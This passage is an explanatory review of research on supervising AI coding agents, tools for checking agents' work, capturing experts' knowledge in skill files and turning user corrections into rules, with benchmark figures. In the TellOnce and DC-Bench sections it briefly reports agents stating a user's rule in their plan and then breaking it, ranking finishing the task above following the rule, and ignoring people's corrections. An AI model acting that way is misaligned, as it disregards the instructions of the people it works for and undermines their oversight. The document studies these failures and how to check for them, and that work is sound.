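Finally, developers tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that "they looked legit." The researchers see signs here of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and was more confident when they agreed. Comparing their answers can expose a random error, but both agents may make the same mistake if the request is misleading.

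The researchers regard these shortcuts as imperfect but necessary. Agents produce more than people can check in full, so developers aim for a review that is good enough. At first, one of the two researchers who analysed the interviews saw the shortcuts as risky, while the other saw them as ways of coping. Both now call for a debate about which shortcuts are acceptable and which need safeguards. The interviews show why developers take shortcuts but not how many errors get through as a result, so they can't settle that debate.

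For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use agents for about 40 minutes each on tasks from their own projects, then asked them to draw a diagram of how they supervised the agents. The researchers compared the results with an older account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, in which judging the machine's work is part of monitoring it.

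The developers treated these as separate stages. While the agent ran, some of them stopped watching to supervise another agent, do other work or watch YouTube. They then had to judge work they hadn't seen the agent do. Reviewing the finished work also exposed gaps in the plan. One developer explained that a plan can't capture everything they intend, so the agent guesses the rest, and the guesses become visible only in the finished work.

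Reviewing usually took several passes. One developer counted how many of the agreed tests had passed and then tried the feature by hand with random input. When developers found a problem, they gave the agent new instructions or made the change themselves if that was quicker.

Park and colleagues also analysed 102 discussion threads on Reddit, where developers described giving part of the review to other agents. Some used models from different companies, hoping they would miss different errors. Others ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, because a reviewer told to look for everything tended to give generic advice. One developer said that by the time they looked at a change, other checks had already dealt with the obvious mistakes. This leaves developers more attention for harder problems, but the remaining errors are the ones the agents couldn't find.

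These are accounts of what developers do, and Park and colleagues didn't measure whether it works. The developers in the live sessions also knew they were being watched and had seen the older framework before drawing their own diagrams.

### Aids for finding the evidence that matters

Researchers have tried many ways to help people check AI output, including warnings, explanations and apologies. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) notes that such aids often improved error detection or speed, but that researchers know little about how and why members of the public check AI output. Two studies from 2026 tested aids for checking agents' work. These aids pick out or reorganise the useful parts of a long record.

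Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL to shorten the search for the evidence behind an agent's answer. A language model picks out the web pages that the agent relied on, and the system reopens them as working pages, with the agent's searches and filters still in place and the relevant parts highlighted. If the agent looked for flats in Highland Park when the user had asked for Detroit, the user can see the wrong location and change it on the page. If the system returns no pages, the user can tell that the agent answered without finding any support. The system found about 86% of the pages that the researchers had picked as relevant, so it can miss something important.

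In an experiment with HANSEL, 14 people checked eight answers from web agents, half of them wrong, and corrected any that needed it. They used HANSEL for four answers and an ordinary chat window with links to the agent's sources for the other four. The full record was available in both cases. People who gave the correct answer took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it, and they reported less effort with HANSEL.

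Accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, people gave the correct answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without. Their confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Some people started their own investigation from the pages, but others mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps. People saved time and felt more confident without clearly catching more errors, as with the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built.

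*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain in detection. Its system, Trace2Flow, turns the record of a finished task into a diagram of the steps and the information passed between them. The user can open any step to see what went in and what came out. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed office tasks, such as screening job applicants or sorting news articles, with and without the diagram. They recognised that the task had gone wrong in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram (65%) and 7 of 23 without it (30%).

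How much the diagram helped depended on the type of error. In one task, the user's request had mixed up two groups of articles, so the relevant ones went to a spreadsheet instead of a team chat. The diagram showed the wrong route, and 5 of 6 people noticed the error, compared with 1 of 6 without the diagram. In another task, the agent read a list of existing customer reviews but didn't use it to remove duplicates. The diagram showed this only as a missing connection, and 2 of 6 people noticed, compared with none of 5 without the diagram.

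How people used the information also mattered. Those who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the original request or rerunning a step, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10. But the people who compared sources may have been more careful to begin with, so telling everyone to do the same might not work as well.

A more serious problem with the 65% is that every task in the study contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%. Scores would also have risen if the diagram merely made people more suspicious, and the experiment can't show how often they would have rejected good work. The HANSEL study did include correct answers, and people handled 27 of 28 correctly with the aid, compared with 25 of 28 without it.

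The diagram helped least when the steps were fine and the mistake was in the content. In the task about job applicants, the agent had accepted a fictional place as a location in Europe. Three of six people noticed this with the diagram, compared with two of six without it. A similar diagram at the clinic could show that the agent never opened the folder of scanned post, but not that this insurer rejects letters worded in a certain way, because only the billing specialist knows that.

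## Getting expert judgement into written guidance

The clinic's agent can use the billing specialist's knowledge only if someone puts it into words. The specialist could write the guidance, or a colleague could interview the specialist and write it up. A language model could also read the specialist's past requests and infer what guided them. These methods differ in how much they depend on the specialist's ability to explain.

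### What experts leave out

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person uses but can't fully put into words. The specialist may see that a letter looks wrong well before they can say why. Similarly, most people can recognise a face but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out.

This caused practical trouble for the builders of expert systems, the commercial AI programs of the 1980s. An expert system applied if-then rules, often hundreds, to the facts of a case. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert, wrote the answers down as rules, ran them on test cases and took the mistakes back to the expert. The work was slow, partly because experts left out exceptions and steps that seemed too obvious to mention. Builders called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. A language model needs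 far fewer rules, since its training already covers what physiotherapy is and what an insurer does. But training can't supply one insurer's unwritten preferences.

In an ordinary interview, experts describe their work from memory. Cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for studying how people think on the job, gives them more help. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training* lists several of its techniques. Researchers watch the expert work, ask them to think aloud, prompt recall with probing questions, or go through a critical incident in detail. At the clinic, an interviewer might ask the specialist what revealed the problem with a request they stopped last month. Swaby, Shu and colleagues (2022) describe these methods as a way to pass on clinicians' tacit knowledge, especially for cases where a less experienced colleague might apply a guideline that doesn't fit. Militello (2026),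 who helped develop a more practical version of the method, reports using cognitive task analysis to design training in recognising sepsis.

Studies of surgeons suggest that experts omit much of what they do when they explain a procedure. Researchers filmed three expert surgeons thinking aloud while teaching colonoscopy to beginners, then asked each one questions based on the recordings and used the answers to list 26 steps and 14 decision points. While teaching, the three surgeons had described only 50%, 30% and 26% of the "how-to" steps and 43%, 25% and 38% of the decisions. In a similar comparison, using a reference list that three other surgeons had helped create, experts left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions.

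These figures measure what experts fail to mention, including knowledge they can express. The colonoscopy list came from the surgeons' own interviews, so they could describe the missing steps when someone asked the right questions. They may also have left out some steps deliberately, to avoid overloading a beginner. The list leaves out any knowledge that none of the surgeons could put into words, so the comparison can't show how much of it there was.

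### Writing guidance and drawing it out

Experts often put their guidance for an agent in a skill file. The file has a name, a short description and a body of instructions, and may come with scripts and reference material. The agent first sees only the name and description, then loads the rest if the file seems relevant to the task.

Most authors don't follow the usual advice for writing these files. Hong and Imani (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, collected recommended practices from 29 sources and built an automatic detector for violations. Over 99% of the real skill files they checked broke at least one recommendation. That figure doesn't show that the files work badly, because almost any file will break at least one recommendation if the list is long enough. But the flaws rarely disappeared as the files changed, which suggests that few people go back and repair them.

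Experts may still include things that a recording of their work would miss. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) compares hand-written skill files with files generated from recordings of computer use. In its examples, the hand-written files had more rules for checking results and recovering from errors, while the generated ones had more reusable sequences of actions. This makes sense if most recorded tasks went smoothly, because the recordings would then contain few errors to learn from.

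A case study at Siemens shows what an interviewer can add. Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues built an agent that writes code to plot the results of engineering simulations (*How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, 2026). The simulation software tests many versions of a product, such as a car battery, to find one that is both light and strong. Users often needed an expert's help to produce a useful plot.

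The researchers interviewed an expert in the software and an expert in data visualisation separately, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They asked the experts to walk through their usual process and discuss example tasks. The software expert said any analysis should begin by checking whether the objectives have converged, meaning the results have settled down. The visualisation expert wanted solid lines for converged quantities and dashed lines for the rest, no more than two quantities on a plot, and the best design always visible.

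The researchers turned clear if-then rules into program code and put guidelines that require judgement into the model's standing instructions. The first plots were still uninformative and had visual flaws, so the researchers collected more rules about the three most frequently used plot types. Twelve evaluators then rated the agent's output for five requests on a scale from 0 to 3. The agent averaged 2.60, compared with 0.85 for a version that had code examples and manuals but not the experts' rules. For two of the requests, the version without the rules put 14 quantities on one plot, with a scale too extreme for the plot to be useful.

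The gap is large, but it comes from five requests at one company. The full agent also had other additions, such as a component that sorted requests by type, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the rules. A high rating also doesn't mean the agent had matched the experts. In a separate comparison, an expert's plot showed one design trade-off more clearly than the agent's, and the agent couldn't yet detect outliers.

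Ulan uulu and colleagues call some of the knowledge they captured tacit, but they also report that the experts stated clear rules directly in the interviews. The case is therefore better evidence that a few hours of questions can collect what experts can say but haven't written down. The second round was useful too, because a bad plot gives an expert something specific to object to.

*KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a report from a Shanghai company and Tongji University, combines interviews with work records. For each case, its platform stores the context, what the practitioner noticed, the judgement, the action, the limits on that action and the outcome, and prompts for missing details. Without recorded limits, an agent can easily apply a good rule to the wrong case. In a test with 177 questions, the agent scored 70.6 without help, 79.8 when it could search the raw records, and 89.6 with the processed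 experience. The company tested its own product and used scores reported on its own platform, so these gains need an independent check.

### Inferring guidance from what experts did

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can write better guidance by studying experts' work than experts can by explaining it. The study used 700 excerpts from real maths tutoring conversations with children in grades one to five. Each excerpt ends with a child's mistake and an inexperienced tutor's reply. Earlier researchers had also asked expert teachers how they would have replied to the same mistakes.

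Those earlier researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and turned the answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues used this guide to represent what experts can articulate. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write three more guides. One relied only on the model's existing knowledge. For the other two, they gave the model 320 of the conversations, with both the novices' and the experts' replies. One of these had to have three steps, like the experts' guide, while the other could take any form.

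In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to mistakes in 122 conversations it hadn't seen. In the second, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths each read one of the guides or none, looked at three worked examples, and then replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and in the first experiment also for how human they sounded. The last column of the table shows how far the novices' replies scored below the experts' replies to the same mistakes.

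| Guidance | GPT-4o's gain over no guidance | Novices' gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Experts' guide, three steps | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Model's guide, no conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Model's guide from conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Model's guide from conversations, any form | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The free-form guide inferred from the conversations beat the experts' guide in both experiments, by 0.25 points when GPT-4o wrote the replies and by 0.52 points when novices did. Both differences were statistically significant. Novices using the inferred guide scored about as well as the experts.

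A model that writes the guides and some of the replies, and also scores everything, may favour its own style. To check the scoring, Cho and colleagues asked eight student tutors, who averaged 35 months of maths tutoring experience, to rate 40 replies without knowing which guidance each was based on. The correlation between the tutors' ranking and GPT-4o's was 0.71 overall (1 would be perfect agreement), 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness. The main results also held when xAI's Grok did the scoring, and repeating the whole first experiment with two Claude models from 2025 gave largely similar results. An older, weaker Claude model failed to write useful guides, and with that model the experts' guide did better.

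The inferred guide's advantage for novices came from caring, where scores were 0.82 points higher than with the experts' guide. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The second of the inferred guide's eight steps was to acknowledge the child's effort, and the last was to end with encouragement. About 60% of the replies novices wrote with this guide began with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The experts' guide listed encouraging the child as just one of ten possible strategies.

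Part of the inferred guide's success may therefore come from stating a simple piece of advice prominently. The experts surely knew that children need encouragement, and their guide mentioned it, but it didn't tell beginners to start there. The guide's form clearly mattered, because the three-step guide that the model wrote from the same 320 conversations helped novices no more than the experts' guide did. But a free choice of form wasn't enough on its own. The guide GPT-4o wrote without any conversations had nine steps, including two about the child's confidence and the tutor's tone, and it did no better than the experts' guide.

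Another test weakens the claim that the model had uncovered tacit knowledge. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o general teaching tips from university websites, and its replies scored about as well overall as with the inferred guide. By this measure, the tips would also have beaten the experts' guide. The inferred guide did produce more useful replies than the tips, by 0.40 and 0.60 points for the two sets tested, so the model had learned something specific to maths. Replies based on the tips made up for this mainly by sounding more caring.

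The scale may also miss some of what makes an expert good. In the first experiment, the experts' own replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than GPT-4o's replies without any guidance. If expertise hardly shows in the scores, matching the experts' score is a modest achievement. The study rated single replies and didn't measure whether any child learned more.

The method should work best for jobs that resemble the tutoring task, where the tutor's whole action is a short piece of text, the situation fits into a few lines, and hundreds of examples show a weak and a strong response to the same problem. The clinic's work is partly like this. Given several hundred accepted and rejected requests, a model might find the wording that this insurer dislikes, even if the specialist has never been able to describe it. But the records may leave out a phone call that settled a case or a draft that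 the specialist threw away, and rare problems may appear only once or twice. The study shows that an organisation with good records shouldn't rely on interviews alone, but it doesn't show that inferred guidance would be better than an expert's in medicine, law or engineering.

### What written guidance is worth to an agent

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skill files help agents on 87 tasks in eight fields. Most of the tasks would take a specialist at least an hour. Contributors took the files from public collections or based them on their own experience. A file could explain how to do a kind of task but could not contain the answer, and the instructions didn't specify which file the agent should use. Automatic tests checked whether the agent had succeeded.

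Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. For three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skill files before starting the task.

| Agent | No file | Change with human-curated files | Change with the agent's own files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
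| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

The agents' own files lowered success for several reasons. Sometimes the agent never found the file it had written, or writing it took effort away from the task. In other cases, the agent confidently wrote down wrong advice. An agent that doesn't know a procedure can't learn it by writing it down. But the first two problems have little to do with the quality of the advice, so the drop in success overstates how bad the advice was.

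The average gain from the human-curated files probably overstates what a typical skill file would do, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks from the benchmark if the files made no measurable difference. Even after this selection, the agent did worse with the files on 13 of the 87 tasks, though by no more than 7.4 points on any of them. Some files prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure or replaced a better approach that the agent would have chosen itself. People writing skill files could avoid some of this harm by stating when a procedure doesn't apply and giving a simpler alternative.

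The files helped most where the agent was least likely to know the procedure. They added 28.8 points in natural science, but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Compact files added 19.0 points and standard-length files 21.5, while the most comprehensive ones added 0.7. Different tasks had different files, so the long ones may have belonged to tasks that were harder to explain. Still, the most useful files contained details an agent can't guess, such as working scripts, quirks in a data source or the exact format of an output. The clinic's specialist would probably do better to write half a page about this insurer's habits than a full manual on insurance approval.

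*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) found a similar pattern in investment management. Across eight models, the average score was 0.366 without skill files, 0.528 with human-written ones and 0.371 with files the agent wrote for itself. These averages exclude a ninth model, which scored zero throughout. The agents that wrote their own files used about twice as many tokens for almost no benefit.

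Much of the gain from the human-written files seems to come from the software supplied with them. Agents given the files also received tested scripts and financial tools, which the agents without files didn't have. Scores rose from 0.247 to 0.719 on one type of portfolio optimisation, which requires heavy calculation, but didn't improve on a task that mostly involved extracting figures from company filings. The study therefore shows the value of a package prepared by experts, but it can't separate the effect of the written advice from that of the software.

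General guidance for a whole software project has shown much less benefit. Many projects include a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness adds to the context for every task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had provided such files. The agents did each task with the developers' file, with a file written by a model, and with no file.

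Compared with no file, the developers' files raised success by 2.4% on average and the model-written ones lowered it by 2%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file was. On another 300 tasks from better-known projects, model-written files also made no clear difference. Model-written files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

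The agents did act on the files. They used one tool for managing software packages 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. But the overviews in many files didn't help them find the relevant code sooner, probably because they could already find it by searching. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that an agent can't get from the project itself, such as unusual conventions.

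The evaluation may miss some of the value of those conventions. It counted a task as solved if the program passed its tests, and a program can pass while ignoring the team's preferred structure or style. A developer might write such a file mainly to avoid repeating those preferences. The agents also worked in Python, which models already write very well, so guidance may matter more in less common languages. The result still shows that an agent can follow written guidance faithfully, at extra cost, without solving more tasks.

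### Skill files that a model writes and tests

In these benchmarks, agents that wrote their own files did not find out whether the files worked. A newer approach lets the model try a file on practice tasks and revise it. *SkillEvolver* (2026) reported in May that agents using such files scored 56.9% on 83 of the SkillsBench tasks, compared with 43.6% with human-curated files and 29.9% with no file. The human-curated files still did better on 21 of the 83 tasks and tied on 38, so the lead came from much higher scores on some of the others. The human-curated files tended to do better where a task depended on a specialised language or convention.

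*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took the idea further in October. Its system starts with a nearly empty file containing only general advice. An agent tries a practice task with the file, and a second agent, the optimiser, reads the record of the attempt to see what went wrong. The optimiser writes one or two revised files, tests them and sends them to a separate reviewer, which rejects changes that do nothing or can't be used. The optimiser then picks a version to develop further, and can create up to four revisions in total. It follows its own skill file, which the system had improved beforehand in the same way.

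On the same 83 tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the results were:

| Skill file | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Optimised by Skill∞ | 60.7% |
| Human-curated | 56.4% |
| Optimised by SkillEvolver | 54.5% |
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent without testing | 42.9% |

The optimised files also scored higher with an older model (66.5% against 61.2%) and with a different harness (56.9% against 53.3%). But these comparisons depend on the setting. SkillEvolver scored 13 points higher than the human-curated files in its own study, but about 2 points lower in this one.

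The 4.3-point lead is also uneven across fields. On the five mathematics tasks, the optimised files reached 92% and the human-curated ones 40%. Without those tasks, the lead would shrink to about 1.3 points. The optimised files also did much better in software engineering (65.7% against 47.1%) and media production, and the two were equal on office work. The human-curated files were ahead in cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%), natural science (67.1% against 57.1%) and finance (37.8% against 26.7%). Each field had only 5 to 14 tasks, so these figures are rough.

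The human authors also had a harder job. They wrote their files independently of the benchmark and didn't get the same chance to revise them, whereas the optimiser could test each version and see why it failed. It could also read the tests and reference solutions for its practice tasks, though not for the tasks that produced the final scores. The study didn't try starting the optimiser from a human-curated file, which might have worked better than either approach alone.

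An optimised skill file can get its knowledge from a solution supplied with a practice task, as one example in Tao and colleagues shows. The task was to export the parts of a 3D model as separate files. With the starting file, the agent failed every time because it grouped some parts wrongly and put them in the wrong position. The optimiser compared a failed attempt with the supplied program that had produced the correct answer, found the rule for grouping and positioning parts, and wrote it into the skill file with a script. The agent then passed all five trials.

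These results undermine the claim that only an expert can write guidance that helps an agent. A model can now write files that match or beat human-curated ones on average, without interviewing anyone. However, the human-curated files weren't necessarily written by leading experts, so better authors might have set a higher standard. The results are weaker evidence that agents can do without experts' knowledge altogether. Models did well when they had expert replies, tests or reference solutions to learn from, but the guidance they wrote from their own knowledge alone was usually no better than none, and sometimes worse. The tutoring study is a partial exception, because the guide GPT-4o wrote unaided did about as well as the experts' guide.

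Tao and colleagues note that their method works only where software can reliably score the result, and for many jobs nobody has written such tests. No program can determine whether this insurer will accept the clinic's letter, and the insurer may take weeks to answer. The specialist could provide a standard by marking old requests as good or bad and explaining the difficult ones, although another specialist might mark some of them differently. This may take less skill at explaining than writing a manual, because the specialist judges only one request at a time. Corrections that staff make while using the agent could provide more examples.

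## Turning corrections into rules the agent follows

Saving the nurse's remark about the folder of scanned post may not stop the clinic's agent from repeating its mistake, because the next request concerns a different patient and perhaps a different treatment. The agent needs a general instruction that covers both cases and is in its context when it searches for proof. Several research systems try to produce such instructions automatically from what people say and do while using an agent.

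### Learning from edits and keeping a playbook

Some corrections come without explanation, as when a person rewrites the agent's draft. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposed PRELUDE, a framework for learning from such edits. Their method, CIPHER, has a language model write a short description of the preference behind each edit, such as a wish for brief bullet points. For a new document, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones, combines the preferences stored with them and gives the result to the agent.

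In the tests, GPT-4 simulated a user who wanted different styles for different kinds of document. Across 200 documents per task, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an agent that learned nothing. Two simpler methods inferred one general preference and applied it to every document. On summaries, they led to more editing than no learning, because a user who wants bullet points for an encyclopedia article may want a story for a news item.

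*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addressed a different problem, the loss of detail that can occur when a model rewrites its notes. In one test of an older method, a model condensed 18,282 tokens of accumulated notes to 122 in a single step. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, which was lower than with no notes (63.7%). The paper's system, ACE, therefore keeps a "playbook" of separate short items. One model role draws lessons from finished tasks and another writes them up as new items, which ordinary code merges into the playbook. Each item has counters for how often it helped or misled the agent.

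On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as email and payments, ACE raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.4%. It reached 57.2% without the correct answers, because the agent could still see whether its code had run. Where the agent had no such signal, a playbook could lower accuracy, which fell from 70.7% to 67.3% in one test of labelling financial documents. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) later reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer trial runs.

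### One correction in four steps

*Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes a system that learns from what people tell an agent while it works. The system has four steps: capture, store, retrieve and inject. Suppose a financial analyst asks an agent about Acme, a large corporate client. The agent reports annual recurring revenue (ARR), and the analyst replies, "Use QRR for enterprise revenue," meaning quarterly recurring revenue. The next day, the analyst asks about another company, Beta.

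The system first looks for corrections by searching each message for words such as "wrong", "actually" and "instead". If the search is inconclusive, a language model classifies the message as a correction, an acceptance or a new request. The system then groups the corrections that one person makes before accepting the result, since someone may need several attempts to explain what they want and only the final version matters.

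A model turns each group into a rule, such as "When reporting revenue for an enterprise client, use QRR." The rule leaves out Acme's name so that it also applies to Beta, and keeps the word "enterprise" so that it doesn't change reports on small clients. The model labels the rule as being about content or format. It also gives the rule a trigger, which is the point in the recorded session where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake. If the agent looked up Acme's client type and then requested the wrong revenue figure, the trigger would be the result of the lookup.

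The system also learns from mistakes that nobody corrected. A separate model reads only the agent's tool calls and their results, looking for patterns such as a call that fails and then succeeds with a different setting. When Vahdat and Vaezipoor gave this model the whole conversation, it produced rules about everything.

In the second step, the system stores the rule with its trigger and the name of the person who gave the correction. It also removes duplicates, merges rules that agree, and replaces an earlier rule if the person who gave it has since changed it.

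When the agent starts on Beta, the system has to find the rule again. It runs two searches, one for text with a similar meaning and one for matching keywords. Their scores aren't on the same scale, so the system combines the rankings instead:

combined score = 1/(60 + r1) + 1/(60 + r2)

Here r1 is an item's place in the first search and r2 its place in the second. If the QRR rule comes third in both, its score is 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317. Another rule, about how to display Acme's revenue, comes first in one search and tenth in the other, for a score of 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307. The QRR rule scores higher because both searches rank it fairly high. Without the 60, the scores would be 0.67 and 1.10, and the other rule would win because of its one first place.

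Search works badly for rules about format. The rule "Include USD next to amounts" has nothing in common with a question about Beta, so neither search is likely to find it. The system therefore supplies format rules at the start of every task.

The last step, injection, puts the rule into the agent's context. Rules that apply from the start go in before the user's request, as an invented exchange between the user and the agent. After each tool call, the system searches again, using everything the agent has found so far, and adds any newly triggered rules to the standing instructions. For example, the agent may not know that Beta is an enterprise client until it looks Beta up. The system then adds the QRR rule, just before the agent chooses a revenue figure.

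### How well the rules worked

Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested the system on their own benchmark, DC-Bench, which has 71 scenarios for two kinds of agent, a financial analyst and a customer support assistant. In a typical scenario, the memory system receives a real recording of an agent working on one company, with corrections added by the researchers. A new agent then gets a request about a different company. GPT-4 graded how closely the result followed the corrections, and automatic checks gave a score of zero for clear violations, such as calling a forbidden tool.

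The paper compares five versions of its own system with four others: Mem0 and Zep, which mainly store facts, and AWM and Memp, which derive procedures from past sessions. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and each figure is an average over five runs.

| What the agent received | Compliance | Average tokens added |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0 |
| Memory from Mem0 | 12% | 25 |
| Memory from Zep | 15% | 4 |
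| Procedures from AWM | 34% | 1,207 |
| Procedures from Memp | 49% | 1,545 |
| Excerpts from past sessions (plain retrieval) | 55% | 1,705 |
| Excerpts with labels | 63% | 1,063 |
| Past decisions linked to people and evidence | 70% | 1,651 |
| The same, plus rules from the agent's own tool errors | 82% | 1,641 |
| Compiled rules from corrections and tool errors, supplied when triggered | 95% | 159 |

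Plain retrieval was enough for the QRR correction. It passed that scenario every time, as it did eight of the nine scenarios that tested simple recall. More than half of the full system's 40-point gain over plain retrieval came from 20 scenarios. In ten of them, the corrections were scattered through long or numerous conversations, and compliance rose from 21% with plain retrieval to 100% with the full system. In the other ten, the agent had to learn from its own tool errors, and compliance rose from 10% to 90%. On the 61 scenarios that don't depend on tool errors, overall compliance works out at about 62% with plain retrieval and 96% with the full system.

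The main reason for caution is that one team built the system, its four earlier versions, the benchmark and the grading rubrics, and also adapted AWM and Memp for the test. A team is likely to write scenarios about the problems it has been trying to solve. Compliance stayed between 93% and 97% with five other models, so the result doesn't depend on one model, but every model was tested on the same scenarios. Each scenario also started with an empty memory, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a collection of rules works after months of use.

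### What makes an agent follow a rule

Vahdat and Vaezipoor conclude that agents follow instructions more reliably than descriptions of what happened. In the version that scored 82%, the agent followed instructions compiled from its tool errors but often ignored people's corrections, which it received in their original wording. The final version turned those corrections into instructions too, and compliance rose to 95%. However, that version also changed when and where the rules appeared and how the system handled conflicts, so the test can't isolate the effect of the wording.

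In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) separated some of these effects. They collected corrections that one developer made over about two months and wrote 29 checks to test whether an agent followed them in new tasks. They then gave six models the developer's preferences in different forms.

| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
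| All rules as plain instructions | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with conditions and checks | 70.1% |

Plain instructions worked better than retrieved corrections, in line with the finding from DC-Bench. But even with the full list of rules in their context, the agents violated 45% of the preferences. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then did not follow it, and others treated the rule as less important than finishing the task.

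The TellOnce system therefore checks whether the agent has followed a rule. A program checks simple rules, and a language model judges the evidence for the others. Before using a check, the system tests it on examples that follow the rule, break it or have nothing to do with it. If the agent's work fails a check, the system can block an action or return the work for revision. A rule without a reliable check remains as guidance. At the clinic, a program could easily confirm that the agent had opened the folder of scanned post before reporting that proof was missing.

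In a larger test with simulated users, Zhou and colleagues gave agents the same rules with and without checks. On one benchmark, checks reduced the share of answers that violated a preference from 49.8% to 34.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 84.7% to 68.8% for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On travel planning, where violations were already rare, checks lowered the rate by less than three percentage points. Task scores hardly changed.

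Corrections about the quality of the work helped somewhat more with this. In another test, simulated users pointed out problems in coding tasks, and the agents then started new tasks with the stored rules. Their scores before any new feedback rose from 36.4 to 38.2 with one model and from 37.0 to 38.6 with another.

The timing of retrieval seems to matter most for rules that depend on what the agent finds during a task. In DC-Bench, compliance with conditional rules rose from 53% with plain retrieval to 95% with the final system. Here too, several things changed at once, but timing is a plausible cause because a search at the start can't match a client type that the agent hasn't looked up yet. *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for an agent that writes corrections to health misinformation. Each stored lesson has a trigger and belongs to one phase: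 analysing the claim, gathering evidence or writing the note.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor added a one-sentence justification to each rule, and compliance stayed the same or fell slightly with every model they tested. They suggest that a reason prompts the model to judge whether the rule is worth following. That judgement may be useful when a rule doesn't fit the case, so a test of compliance could understate the value of reasons. People who maintain the rules also need to know why each one exists, and a system could store that information without giving it to the agent.

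A badly chosen rule can make an agent perform worse than one with no memory. In a DC-Bench scenario that tested whether the system applied rules to cases they don't fit, the agent without memory scored 100%. Plain retrieval scored 40%, and the next three versions of the system scored zero. Only the final version, which adds nothing unless a rule applies, matched the agent without memory. A test that covers only cases where a rule should apply would miss this harm.

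### When users disagree

Suppose one analyst wants QRR for enterprise clients and another wants ARR. Decision Context keeps both rules, marks them as conflicting and decides which to supply at each request. An analyst who made either correction gets their own rule. Anyone else gets the rule supported by more corrections, or neither rule if there is a tie.

In DC-Bench, the system passed all three scenarios on handling different users' corrections. The version that scored 70% also passed all three, although it had no such procedure and only recorded who gave each correction. In simple cases, most of the benefit may therefore come from recording who gave each correction.

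The procedure suits matters of preference but is less suitable for questions that have a correct answer. A nurse who has misunderstood an insurer's requirement, for example, would keep getting the mistaken rule even if the billing specialist had recorded the correct one.

### A verdict compared with a correction

People don't always say what an agent should have done. A customer may reject an answer without explaining why, and an insurer may turn down a request with only a standard code. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested how much an agent can learn from a bare verdict and how much more it learns from a full correction. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

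Their agent handled customer service for a simulated bank and could search about 700 policy documents. It went through the full set of 97 tasks four times, with a language model playing the customer in a new conversation for each attempt. An attempt counted as a success if the bank's database ended up in the correct state.

One group of agents learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. After a success, the agent wrote a rule in the form "WHEN this situation, THEN this action." After a failure, it could record only what to avoid, since it didn't know the right answer. Another group also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure and wrote a "WHEN-THEN" rule from it. The comparison group could search the policy documents but remembered nothing between attempts.

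| Model and measure | No memory | Verdict only | Verdict and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, success rate over all attempts | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Mistral Large, tasks solved at least once | 13 | 16 | 32 |
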